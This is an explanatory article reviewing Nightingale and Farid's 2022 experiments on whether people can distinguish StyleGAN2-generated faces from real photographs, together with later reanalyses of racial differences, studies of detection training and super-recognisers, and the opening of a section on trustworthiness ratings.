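# Nightingale and Farid's 2022 study of whether people can tell AI-generated faces from real ones, and which they trust more

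## How the study was built: the faces, the participants and the measures

Image generators can produce convincing portraits of people who do not exist, called synthetic faces. Nightingale and Farid (2022) report three online experiments in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, testing how well people tell synthetic faces from photographs of real people and which they trust more. Participants without training labelled 48.2% of the faces correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A second group, given training and feedback, labelled 59.0% correctly. A third group rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones.

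Sophie Nightingale is a psychologist at Lancaster University. Hany Farid is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in detecting manipulated images. They introduce their question with a prank. Over the Christmas break of 2019, Riley Walz, a high school student in upstate New York, invented a candidate for Congress named Andrew Walz. Walz (2020) writes in *This Candidate Does Not Exist* that the website took about twenty minutes. The profile picture came from This Person Does Not Exist, a site that shows a new synthetic face on each reload. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, listed the candidate, and in February 2020 Twitter gave the account a blue checkmark. The account had ten followers when CNN exposed it, in a story CBS News ran as *High School Student Creates Fake 2020 Congressional Candidate, Twitter Verifies The Account*.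 Neither Twitter nor Ballotpedia had asked for proof of identity, so the case is better evidence of how easily anyone can obtain a synthetic face than of how well one deceives people. Nightingale and Farid wanted to know whether such a picture would convince an ordinary user.

### How the generator works

The study's synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, which at the start of training is noise. The discriminator takes either one of the generator's pictures or a photograph of a real person and outputs a score for how likely it is to be a photograph. Since the training program has the right answer, it can adjust the discriminator's weights to make its next scores slightly more accurate. It then adjusts the generator's weights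 in the direction that would have raised the scores of the generator's own pictures. The two adjustments alternate over many pictures until the discriminator does no better than guessing.

Training improves the generator network over many rounds. Farid, in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, simplifies this by describing a single picture that goes back and forth and improves with each round. After training, the discriminator is no longer used, and the generator turns new random numbers into a new face in one pass.

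The first GANs, in 2014, made faces of only 32 by 32 pixels (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *GAN-generated Faces Detection*). StyleGAN, from the chip company NVIDIA, made large and mostly realistic portraits that still had recognisable faults, such as blob-like smears and irises of two different colours. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) analysed several of its characteristic faults and changed the network's design and training to remove them, producing StyleGAN2. NVIDIA had already released StyleGAN3 when Nightingale and Farid's study appeared, as The Decoder pointed out at the time.

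NVIDIA trained StyleGAN2's face generator on FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ), a collection of photographs from Flickr. It contains 70,000 images, with considerable variation in age, ethnicity, background and accessories, according to UCLA Deep Vision's *An Analytical Dive into What FID is Measuring* (2022).

This kind of training rewards a generator for producing pictures that another network classifies as real, which doesn't guarantee that people will also take them for real. Software may still detect pictures that do convince people. Wang and colleagues list several detection programs that score 95% or more on StyleGAN2 faces. An experiment was needed to find out whether people could do similarly well.

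### Choosing and matching the 800 faces

Nightingale and Farid selected 400 faces generated by StyleGAN2, 50 in each of eight groups: women and men who looked Black, East Asian, South Asian or White, over a range of apparent ages. The balance came from this selection. Scientific American mistakenly attributed it to the photographs used to train the network, but in *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) counted about 69% of those photographs as White.

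The researchers also used only faces with plain or blurred backgrounds and left out those with obvious rendering faults. Farid says a StyleGAN face can have mismatched earrings, for example, or a strange growth of texture on a shoulder. He adds that viewers often miss even glaring faults in the background because they look mainly at the eyes and mouth.

The researchers then matched each synthetic face with a real one, using steps described in *Synthetic faces*, a conference abstract that preceded the paper (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). A neural network converted each picture into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for faces that look alike to people. For each synthetic face, the researchers searched FFHQ for the photographs with the closest numbers and chose one by hand, excluding any with a complex background or other people in view. Miller and colleagues, who later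 reused some of the faces, add that the paired faces match as closely as possible in posture and expression.

Matching the real photographs to the synthetic faces kept participants from scoring well by judging the backgrounds instead of the faces. If the researchers had drawn the real photographs at random, many would have shown a cluttered room or part of another person. The screened synthetic faces had no such clutter, so participants could have answered "real" whenever they saw it. Matching also kept the real set from containing, for example, more children or more smiles than the synthetic one. The two sets share their cropping and general picture quality because the real photographs come from the collection used to train the generator.

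The real and synthetic faces are also aligned in the same way. StyleGAN's training and synthesis both fix the position of the face, so the eyes are level and equally far apart in every picture. Ordinary profile photographs lack this regularity, and Farid's *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces* presents a detection technique that exploits it. Participants in the experiments could not use it as a clue, because the FFHQ photographs have the same alignment. Matching therefore gives a fair test of the faces themselves, but it removes a clue that a person comparing a dozen suspicious accounts might notice.

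The screening is easier to object to. If researchers discard the failed images, their participants' score reflects StyleGAN2's better output and is little guide to the rest, so the unqualified claim in the paper's title goes further than the experiment. Nightingale acknowledged to Scientific American that not every generated image is indistinguishable from a real face. She and Farid didn't test an unscreened set, so we can't tell from their data how much difference the screening made.

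Later work gives some idea of how much difference hand-picking pictures can make. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, studied pictures from diffusion models, newer generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. They had chosen 450 pictures out of more than 3,000 for their realism. They then took 39 of these, generated 482 more from the same text prompts, and showed viewers all of the new ones. The chosen pictures were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the unpicked ones. For chosen pictures that only 30% to 50% of viewers had caught, the advantage over their unpicked counterparts was 31 percentage points; for those that more than 80% had caught, it was 4. Many of these pictures showed whole bodies or groups of people, which leave more room for mistakes than a head against a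 plain background, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to StyleGAN2 portraits, though its direction presumably does.

Miller and colleagues defend the screening by arguing that people who use synthetic faces outside the laboratory screen them too. That seems right for somebody like Riley Walz, who needed only one portrait and could reload the page until a good one turned up. The defence is weaker for an operation that needs thousands of accounts, because somebody has to look at every picture. Kamali and colleagues call human selection a bottleneck for producing fake images at scale.

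It also covers only the removal of failures. Miller and colleagues criticise a 2022 study by Tucciarelli and colleagues for using faces preselected as particularly realistic, which makes the study more likely to find that people mistake synthetic faces for real ones. Nightingale and Farid's rule, that faces should have no obvious faults, is acceptable by that standard, although they had to judge for themselves which faults were obvious.

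### What the participants did

All three experiments drew on the same 800 faces. Each used a new group of paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, with 315 in the first experiment, 219 in the second and 223 in the third. Each person saw 128 faces, one at a time and with no time limit, and half of the faces were synthetic. The 2021 abstract gives the most detail about the first experiment, in which the selection was balanced by gender and race, with 16 faces from each of the eight groups. Participants answered "real" or "synthetic" and did not know that the split was half and half. A brief tutorial had shown them examples of both kinds, but they were "untrained" in the sense that nobody had taught them which faults to look for.

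Unlike the study's participants, somebody scrolling past a profile picture has no particular reason to ask whether the person exists, and sees only a small picture for a moment. Kamali and colleagues varied the viewing time at random and found that people recognised 72% of AI-generated images after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. While preparing their pictures for *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues noticed that very small ones made the task even more difficult, "if not impossible", so they barred participants from using phones. The 2022 experiments made the task easier in both respects, though paid workers may hurry even without a time limit. People who score at chance under such conditions are unlikely to do better while scrolling.

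The participants saw only the face, without the context that can help a reader spot a fake profile. A profile picture comes with a name, a history of posts and a list of followers, and a reader who wondered about Andrew Walz could have noticed that no newspaper had ever mentioned him.

The even split between real and synthetic faces is also artificial, and it affects how well the percentages apply outside the study. If one profile picture in a hundred were synthetic, a person who judged every picture to be real would be right 99% of the time and would never catch a fake.

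### Accuracy, response bias and d′

Accuracy is the share of all faces, real and synthetic, that a person labels correctly. With equal numbers of each, someone who guesses gets 50% on average, and so does someone who always answers "real". Response bias, a general tendency to give one answer more than the other, therefore can't be detected from accuracy alone.

Psychologists therefore also use d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well someone separates two kinds of item, whichever answer they favour. Call it a hit when a participant labels a synthetic face "synthetic", and a false alarm when they give a real face that label. Then

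d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts the proportions of hits and false alarms into positions on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A participant who calls 84% of the synthetic faces and 50% of the real ones "synthetic" has a d′ of 1 − 0, or 1. Another, with 69% hits and 31% false alarms, gets 0.5 − (−0.5), which is also 1. The two separate the faces equally well, although the first says "synthetic" two times out of three and the second half the time. Somebody who says it to 90% of the faces of either kind has a d′ of 0. A clearly negative d′ means that the person picks up some difference between the two kinds of face but labels them the wrong way round.

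In their 2021 abstract, Nightingale and colleagues, including StyleGAN2 co-designer Jaakko Lehtinen, reported a d′ of −0.09, so close to zero that the participants were in effect guessing. They also reported no response bias, based on a β (beta) of 0.99, where 1 means no leaning toward either answer.

The abstract almost certainly describes the data of experiment 1 rather than an earlier, independent finding, so the two should be counted as one study. Both had 315 participants from the same marketplace, the same number of synthetic faces and 128 trials. The statistics also agree. Miller and colleagues reanalysed the answers from experiment 1 and published how often participants took each kind of face for human, separately for White and non-White faces. If White faces count for a quarter of the total, participants labelled about 44.8% of the synthetic faces and 48.5% of the real ones "synthetic",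 which gives an accuracy of 48.1%, a d′ of −0.09 and a β of 0.99.

The β is weaker evidence against bias than it appears. Its logarithm equals d′ multiplied by the strength of the leaning towards one answer, so when d′ is nearly zero, β stays near 1 almost regardless of how people answer. With a d′ of −0.09, even participants who said "real" to 84% of all faces would have a β of about 0.91. The error rates are more informative. By the recalculated figures, participants took 55% of the synthetic faces for real and 48% of the real faces for synthetic, although Farid writes that the two mistakes were equally likely. They answered "real" about 53% of the time, which is a slight leaning towards that answer.

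## Experiment 1: telling real from synthetic without training

The untrained participants averaged 48.2% correct, which Nightingale and Farid describe as close to chance. But the shortfall is too large to be luck, so something about the faces was misleading them. The 315 participants judged 128 faces each, giving about 40,000 answers. If they had all tossed a coin for every face, their average would almost certainly have been between 49% and 51%.

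Nightingale and Farid's participants made more errors on White synthetic faces than on the other synthetic faces. Miller and colleagues point out that Nightingale and Farid did not pursue this difference, and their own 2023 reanalysis starts from it.

### White faces and the rest

Miller and colleagues separated the answers about White faces, a quarter of the set, from those about Black, East Asian and South Asian faces. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, except in the bottom row. The other figures are calculated from theirs.

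| Faces | "Real" answers to synthetic faces | "Real" answers to real faces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41.4% |
| Black, East Asian and South Asian | 50.5% | 51.3% | 50.4% |
| All | 55.2% | 51.5% | 48.1% |

Participants correctly identified 30.5% of the synthetic White faces and 52.2% of the real ones, for an average accuracy of 41.4%. For the other faces, the rates were 49.5% and 51.3%, for an average of 50.4%. Weighting White faces at one quarter and the others at three quarters gives an overall accuracy of 48.1%, which matches the published figure to within rounding.

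The 48.2% is an average of two different results. Participants were guessing on three quarters of the faces. On the White faces, they could separate real from synthetic to some extent but reversed the labels, with a mean d′ of −0.59. (Miller's team calculated d′ for each participant and then averaged; applying the formula to the pooled percentages gives about −0.45.) The team calls this effect AI hyperrealism, in which viewers judge some synthetic faces to be real more often than they do photographs of actual people.

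The effect comes almost entirely from the synthetic White faces. In the column for real faces, White faces got 52.2% "real" answers and the others 51.3%. If participants had simply been more inclined to answer "real" for any White face, the real White faces would also have received noticeably more "real" answers than the other photographs.

### The training data as a cause

Miller and colleagues trace the effect to StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69% of which show White people. They draw on face-space theory, proposed by the psychologist Tim Valentine in 1991, which treats each face as a point in an imaginary space. The dimensions of this space are the ways faces differ, and the average face is at the centre. Most real faces lie fairly near the centre. Distinctive faces lie further out, where they have few neighbours, and people remember them better. Average faces are easier to confuse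 with one another but also seem more familiar and attractive.

A generator learns the most common patterns in its training photographs best, so its faces should cluster near the centre even more than real ones do. Most of the photographs show White people, so Miller's team expect synthetic White faces to cluster most, which would make them look especially typical and therefore plausible.

Two other explanations look weaker. The researchers used the same criteria to screen out visible faults in every racial group, so screening doesn't explain why only White faces show the effect. The participants' own race might matter, since 73% of them were White and people tend to be better at telling apart faces of their own race. But Miller's team found no significant difference between White and non-White participants in how they judged the White faces. The team treats this result cautiously, because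 the own-race advantage depends on which faces a person saw in early life, and that may vary widely among the non-White participants.

Direct evidence on whether StyleGAN2 generates White faces better is mixed. *Are GANs Biased?* (2022) reports preliminary signs, from paid online workers' judgements, that the model makes better faces with lighter skin than with darker skin. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues also used workers' "real" and "fake" labels as a stand-in for image quality, and found no significant difference by race. Miller and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, which is to train one generator on equal numbers of faces from each group, train others on a single group each, and compare the results. Until someone runs that test, the training data is a plausible cause with only indirect support.

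### Confident mistakes

Miller and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 124 White American adults. Each saw 100 of the White faces from the 2022 set, half of them synthetic, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every answer. They judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human, with a mean d′ of −0.49, and the pattern held for men's and women's faces separately. Other viewers therefore make the same mistake, but because the experiment reused the same faces, we can't tell from it whether new StyleGAN2 faces would produce the same result.

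The confidence ratings went against the team's expectations. In other face tasks, such as recognising someone seen before, people who make more errors are usually less confident. Here, participants who judged more of the synthetic faces to be real tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.39. Those who made more errors on the real faces tended to be less confident, as is usual, with a correlation of −0.24.

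Miller's team also calculated meta-d′, a measure of whether a person is more confident when right than when wrong. It was negative for 59% of participants, meaning they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. About half (51%) had both a negative d′ and a negative meta-d′, compared with the roughly 25% expected if answers and confidence were random. The paper likens this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overrate their skill at it. A simpler explanation may be that people rely on a misleading clue. They would then feel surest about the faces where the clue is strongest, and get those faces wrong, even if they didn't overrate their own skill.

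On either interpretation, the practical worry is that someone who is confident about a profile picture has no reason to look into the account before replying, while someone who is unsure may do so.

### What the viewers misread

To find out which clues misled people, Miller and colleagues recruited another 610 participants and did not tell them that any of the faces were synthetic. Each person rated faces on one of 14 attributes, such as attractiveness, symmetry, memorability or how "alive" the eyes looked. The team took some attributes from face-space theory and others from what participants in the previous experiment said they had looked for. They excluded 44 people who guessed that some of the faces were computer-generated.

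As the theory predicted, raters found the synthetic faces more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the real ones. The team then compared these ratings with how often the earlier participants had judged each face to be human. Proportions misled those participants most, because the synthetic faces looked better proportioned and participants took good proportions as a sign of a real person. They also tended to accept faces that seemed familiar or forgettable, and the synthetic faces were more often both.

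Viewers were rightly suspicious of very symmetrical and very attractive faces, since the synthetic faces tended to be more symmetrical and attractive. But these correct inferences affected their answers less than the mistaken ones did. Averageness, which is central to the theory, had no measurable influence of its own on the answers, so if it matters, it does so through related qualities such as familiarity.

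The paper's figures suggest that the 14 attributes explain about half of the hyperrealism effect, although the paper credits them with most of it. The total effect in the statistical model is −0.41, and −0.22 remains after accounting for the attributes, so something else about these faces also makes them look real.

Finally, the team used the average ratings to train a machine-learning program on faces labeled as real or synthetic, then had it classify faces it had not yet seen. It was right 94% of the time, correctly identifying 93 of the 100 synthetic faces and 95 of the 100 real ones. Ordinary people can therefore see and report the information needed to tell these faces apart, even without knowing what it is for.

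The program's 94% score doesn't show that a person could learn to do as well. The program had about 20 people's ratings of each face on each attribute. Averaging these ratings reduced the effect of individual quirks, and the program could find the best way to weight 14 of the averages. A single viewer has only one noisy impression of each attribute. The best of the 124 participants scored 80%.

### What "indistinguishable" covers

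The title of Nightingale and Farid's paper calls synthetic faces "indistinguishable" from real ones. With untrained participants, the word fits the Black, East Asian and South Asian faces taken as a group. It fits the White faces badly, because participants judged synthetic White faces to be real more often than comparable photographs of real White people. To be wrong that consistently, they must have been responding to some difference between the two. For someone setting up a fake account, a synthetic White portrait is therefore more useful than one that is merely indistinguishable from a photograph.

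The racial mix of a test set can therefore change overall accuracy. The same participants would have scored about 41% with only White faces and about 50% with none. This may partly explain why some later experiments found accuracy slightly above chance and others below it, though the experiments also differ in other ways. *Leveraging subjective ratings for deepfake face classification using machine learning* reports that 418 people scored about 52% when judging 160 faces, half of them from StyleGAN2. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people with ordinary face-recognition skills scored below chance on GAN faces before training.

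A further experiment compared 89 ordinary viewers with 36 super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces. The super-recognisers did only slightly better, scoring 57.3% against the ordinary viewers' 50.7%, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*. The Australian National University reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that the researchers had again removed faces with obvious flaws, and that people were still consistently more confident than their scores justified.

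Some faces are easier to classify than others, even within a racial group whose average accuracy is near 50%. For *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), including Nightingale, needed difficult faces that most people still get right. They searched the 800 faces for those with an accuracy between 64% and 84% and found 156, of which 102 were real and 54 synthetic. Each face received about 50 answers in experiment 1, so pure guessing would have put only about 26 faces at 64% or higher.

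Few of the easier synthetic faces seem to have been White. Pearson and colleagues picked 40 synthetic faces from the 54, trying to balance them by gender and race. An even split by race would have included 10 White faces, but they used only 1, along with 16 Black, 14 East Asian and 9 South Asian faces. Presumably they would have used more White faces if more had been available.

At the other extreme, 93% of viewers in Miller and colleagues' experiment judged one synthetic woman's face to be real, and 90% judged a photograph of one real man to be synthetic. The three faces that looked most human to them were all synthetic.

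### Newer generators

StyleGAN2 dates from 2019, and users can't just ask it for a particular kind of person. Kramer and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose chatbot could do as well. They took 96 of the real photographs from the 2022 set, 24 from each of the four racial groups. They gave each one to ChatGPT and asked for a new, fictional person of the same gender and ethnicity, with similar lighting and background. DALL·E, an image generator, produced the pictures. These were cleaner than the Flickr photographs, so the researchers adjusted colour, brightness, contrast and blur by hand until the two matched. No participant saw both a photograph and its synthetic counterpart.

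The 110 participants were right 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50. According to the researchers' statistical model, they recognised about 62% of the real photographs and only 20% of the synthetic faces. Part of that gap arises because participants strongly favoured the answer "real photo", but the negative d′ means that they were again detecting some difference between real and synthetic faces and misinterpreting which kind it indicated.

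In 2022 the reversal appeared only for White faces. It is unlikely to be limited to them here, since three quarters of the faces were not White. If participants had scored 50% on all of those, they would have needed to score about 22% on the White faces to average 43%. The synthetic faces were probably convincing across racial groups, so a shortage of non-White faces in the training data may matter less for newer systems than it seems to have mattered for StyleGAN2.

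Because the photographs of real people were the same, Kramer and colleagues could also compare their participants' answers with those from 2022, photograph by photograph. The correlation was 0.66, and the real people who looked fake to the first group mostly looked fake to the second. Average accuracy on these photographs rose from 51% to 58%. This rise is better read as a greater willingness to call any picture real than as progress, because participants also judged so many synthetic faces to be real.

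The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* describes a 2026 study in which 126 adults aged 18 to 89 lay in a brain scanner and rated how real 80 faces looked. Half the faces were synthetic. Both younger and older adults rated these as more real than the photographs, and the tendency was stronger among older adults.

When participants viewed synthetic faces, the scans showed less activity in the anterior insula, a region that helps pick out important or suspicious information. Natalie Ebner, who led the study, says the weaker response correlates with how real the fake faces seem to people. The weaker response could be one reason the faces convince people, but a face that already looks normal might also give this region less to respond to, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The weaker response also doesn't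 explain the difference between age groups, since activity in the region did not differ significantly between them.

Hyperrealism does not appear with every generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports an experiment with faces from a diffusion model, in which 172 participants judged real faces to be real significantly more often than synthetic ones. The real faces were also slightly more average than the synthetic ones, the opposite of what Miller's team had found with StyleGAN2. In both studies, the more average faces were also the ones judged real more often. But Kramer's group describe DALL·E as a diffusion model too, and their participants did misjudge its faces. The type of generator evidently doesn't determine the result by itself, and the particular model, the prompts and the selection of pictures probably all play a part.

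People's ability to detect AI images in general has fallen towards chance. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that American adults identify pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. These rates cover only AI-generated pictures, so they depend partly on how readily people suspect any picture. If the public has grown more suspicious since the early Midjourney models, people's ability has fallen by more than the 17-point drop suggests.

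Results for faces may differ from those for other pictures. In Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues' *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 players of an online quiz made about 287,000 judgements on many kinds of images. They were right 62% of the time overall and did best on human portraits.

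## Experiment 2: whether training and feedback help

In their second experiment, Nightingale and Farid gave 219 new participants a short lesson on faults that image generators commonly leave in faces. As the participants judged 128 faces, the researchers told them after each answer whether it was right. They averaged 59.0% correct, with a d′ of 0.46, compared with 48.2% correct for the untrained first group. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers call this only a slight improvement.

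The feedback seems to have added little as the experiment went on. Participants scored 59.3% on the first 64 faces and 58.8% on the other 64. If they had been steadily learning from their mistakes, they should have done better in the second half. Either the lesson produced most of the gain, or the feedback helped only during the first few faces. The experiment can't show which, because every participant received both the lesson and the feedback.

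The untrained participants came from the earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to receive training. Both groups were workers from the same marketplace judging the same set of faces, so a difference in natural ability is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 11 points. A difference in effort might explain part of it, since people who are told after every face whether they were right have a reason to look harder. The feedback also continued to the last face, so the experiment never measured how well trained participants did without it, as people must when they look at a profile picture.

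The training was also poorly matched to the test. It taught participants to look for faults in synthetic faces, but the researchers had already excluded faces with obvious faults, so participants could rely only on subtle ones that the screening had missed or allowed.

### Later lessons about visible faults

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) dealt with the comparison problem in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* by assigning people to groups at random. The 184 participants each judged 32 faces, half of them synthetic, with up to 15 seconds per face, and saw no scores until the end. After 16 faces, 95 participants took a lesson while the other 89 had a coffee break. In the lesson, they learned to examine a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and to look for faults such as unnaturally smooth skin, half-formed glasses or mismatched earrings.

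Accuracy in the trained group rose from 67.4% to 71.1%. The control group stayed at about 68%, which left the trained group 2.79 percentage points ahead, a gap small enough to be chance (p = 0.08). After the lesson, trained participants correctly identified more of the synthetic faces (79%, up from 57%) but fewer of the real ones (63%, down from 78%). The share of all faces they called synthetic rose from about 40% to 58%, so they had mostly become more suspicious of faces in general.

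Outside an experiment, that suspicion could do more harm than good. If 10 of 1,000 profile pictures were synthetic, then at these error rates training would raise the number of fakes people caught from about six to about eight, and the number of real people they wrongly suspected from about 219 to about 365.

The lesson's content may be partly to blame. It presented asymmetry and odd proportions as possible signs of a synthetic face, although Miller and colleagues had found that StyleGAN2's faces were more symmetrical and better proportioned than real ones. Still, the trained participants improved most on pictures from a StyleGAN2-based tool. Their recognition rate for these rose from 25% to 63%, while the control group's stayed near 24%. Each half of the test included only four such pictures, and Rehman and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few.

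*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used the newer StyleGAN3 and gave no feedback during the test. The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six synthetic faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact centre of the mouth or a strange hairline. They practised on other faces with feedback, looked at the six examples again, and then took the test.

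Untrained people called only 31% of these synthetic faces synthetic, but called about 46% of the real ones synthetic, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. Trained people recognised 51% of the synthetic faces. Training had removed the tendency to take synthetic faces for real ones, but people's d′ was close to zero, meaning they still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. In a second version of the test, people saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one, so general suspicion could not affect the score. Untrained people were right 42% of the time and trained people 48%.

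Like Nightingale and Farid, Gray and colleagues compared separately recruited groups. In the single-face test, their trained participants took about 3.0 seconds per face, compared with 1.6 for untrained participants, so some of the gain may have come from looking longer.

According to Gray and colleagues, Bray and colleagues (2023) had even less success. One group saw labelled synthetic faces, another received advice about faults once, and a third had that advice repeated during the test. Accuracy was around 60%, and none of the three groups differed significantly from an untrained group.

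### Super-recognisers

Gray's team also tested super-recognisers. Without training, they identified 41% of the synthetic faces and had a d′ of almost exactly zero, about the same as ordinary participants after training. With training, they identified 64%. Training helped both groups by a statistically similar amount, so the researchers infer that super-recognisers' advantage does not come from spotting faults such as strange teeth and hairlines. If they had already been noticing these faults, being told about them should have helped less.

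In Dunn and colleagues' study, described earlier, super-recognisers only slightly outscored ordinary viewers. They responded more to how average and symmetrical a face was, according to ANU, which suggests they use these features as cues, and familiar or forgettable faces misled them less. The two groups' scores overlapped considerably, and the University of New South Wales reports that some ordinary viewers beat some super-recognisers. Skill at recognising people therefore appears only loosely related to skill at spotting synthetic faces.

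PsyPost reports that combining several super-recognisers' answers raised their accuracy further, but Gray and colleagues note that Dunn's team found no such benefit for ordinary viewers. This would be expected if ordinary viewers share the same misconceptions, because pooling answers cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone makes.

By June 2026, Dunn and several researchers from the super-recogniser study had published evidence that people can easily learn to spot synthetic faces. When the super-recogniser study came out that February, ANU had taken the modest advantage it found as a sign that people cannot easily learn this.

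### Teaching people to use overall impressions

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues trained 45 people in a laboratory for about an hour. Participants saw around 100 faces, half of them real and half from StyleGAN3, each labelled as human or AI. They rated every face on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, expressiveness, symmetry, proportionality and attractiveness. These qualities build on the attributes Miller's team had studied. Participants had to notice for themselves that synthetic faces tend to score higher on the last three qualities and lower on the others.

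Participants took tests before and after the training, with faces that had not appeared in it. In one test, they had to pick the synthetic face out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Average accuracy rose from 41% to 81%, according to Oslobođenje's *Foto-detektivi* (2026), a BBC report in Serbian. All 45 people improved, and a few came close to 100%. After the training, their confidence also began to match their accuracy.

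The main comparison is between the same people before and after training. This avoids mismatched groups, but the participants might have improved simply by taking the test twice. Dawel and colleagues ruled this out with a separate test–retest study. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online with new participants. In *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, MacLaurin reports that accuracy there rose by "nearly 30 per cent". That is well short of doubling, although Dawel, Mah and colleagues describe the two sets of results as equally strong in *People can learn to spot AI faces*. The figure may include other tests with smaller gains, since The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans* gives about 30 per cent for both laboratories.

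How long the gain lasts is unknown. Dawel and colleagues list it among the questions still to answer.

Better evidence on durability comes from a training programme called DISCERN-AI. Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024) tested it in four experiments with 661 people in total, reported in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, using faces from StyleGAN2, the generator in the 2022 study. The training takes 15 to 20 minutes and, unlike Dawel's, states its rules openly. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes three parts:

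- Participants first learn about clues that people read the wrong way round, namely the proportions, familiarity and memorability that misled Miller's viewers.
- They then learn to use clues that people overlook, such as a very polished picture, which points to AI.
- Finally, they learn to ignore smooth skin and smiling, which do not help. Rehman's lesson had listed smooth skin as a warning sign.

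According to a University of Southampton outline of the project, participants practise one feature at a time, guessing first and then seeing the right answer. The training raised their performance from below chance to above it, and there was still an effect in a surprise test 20 days later. Participants recognised more of the synthetic faces and wrongly suspected fewer of the real ones, so they had not just become more suspicious overall.

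### Whether 59% is a limit of human vision

The studies used different tests, but d′ puts most of them on a common scale. The table's values for Rehman's and Dawel's participants are approximate, calculated from the published percentages. Dawel's are for the three-face test.

| Participants | Generator | What the training taught | d′ without training | d′ with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | Visible faults | −0.09 | 0.46 |
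| Rehman and colleagues | StyleGAN2-based tool and a diffusion model | Visible faults, region by region | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | StyleGAN3 | Visible faults | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | StyleGAN3 | Visible faults | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Dawel and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | Overall impressions | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The lessons about faults raised d′ by roughly 0.2 to 0.7, and the training on overall impressions raised it by about 1.4. Someone with a d′ of 1.7 and no bias towards either answer would label about 80% of faces correctly when shown one at a time. The 59% accuracy therefore seems to reflect a limit of the lesson, since people can do much better on faces from a newer version of the same generator.

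The amount of practice doesn't explain the difference. Nightingale and Farid's participants were told the right answer for 128 faces, more than the hundred or so in Dawel's training, and were no better at the end than in the middle. They may have focused on the wrong cues. According to Oslobođenje, Alejandro Estudillo, a psychologist at Bournemouth University who was not involved in Dawel's study, told the BBC that people do not process faces by concentrating on individual features. Participants who check earrings and hairlines may pay less attention to whether the face as a whole is oddly forgettable.

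The comparison has weak points. Dawel's participants spent an hour in a laboratory, and they may have seen easier faces, because they started slightly above chance while Gray's untrained viewers scored well below it on faces from the same generator. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign people to one kind of lesson or the other and test them all on the same faces, ideally the 800 from the 2022 study.

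### Whether the lessons will date

Training people to spot faults in AI-generated faces helps only while generators still make those faults. Macdonald (2026), in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, points out that such clues can disappear with a software update or a different prompt. Gray and colleagues describe a precedent in research on morphs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one passport. One team successfully trained people to spot morphs with blurred hair and jawlines. Another team removed those faults, taught subtler signs such as smooth skin, and found no benefit. Gray's team expects training on synthetic faces to lose its effect in the same way, and Rehman's team says its guidelines will need revising for future generators.

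Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will remain useful for longer than flaws in details such as teeth and earrings, because synthetic faces may still tend towards the average after engineers have fixed those flaws. But the training has succeeded only with StyleGAN3, and at least one diffusion model does not follow this pattern. In the experiment with 172 participants described earlier, the real faces were slightly more average than the synthetic ones, so someone trained to suspect average faces would probably have done worse than someone with no training.

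Dawel and colleagues accept that the clues may differ for other generators and suggest replacing the training pictures when they do. This is fairly easy with their method, because participants learn the differences from labelled examples and nobody has to write new rules. In practice, people would still have difficulty knowing which clues to look for, because a profile picture isn't labelled with the generator that made it.

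## Experiment 3: trustworthiness ratings, and how the press reported them

People form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness within milliseconds of seeing the face. Nightingale and Farid wondered whether this impression could help people tell synthetic faces from real ones where careful inspection had failed. It might help if synthetic faces seemed less trustworthy, the researchers explain in Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*. Nightingale told Scientific American that they had expected this result. It would have fitted the "uncanny valley", the unease people often feel at figures that look almost human.

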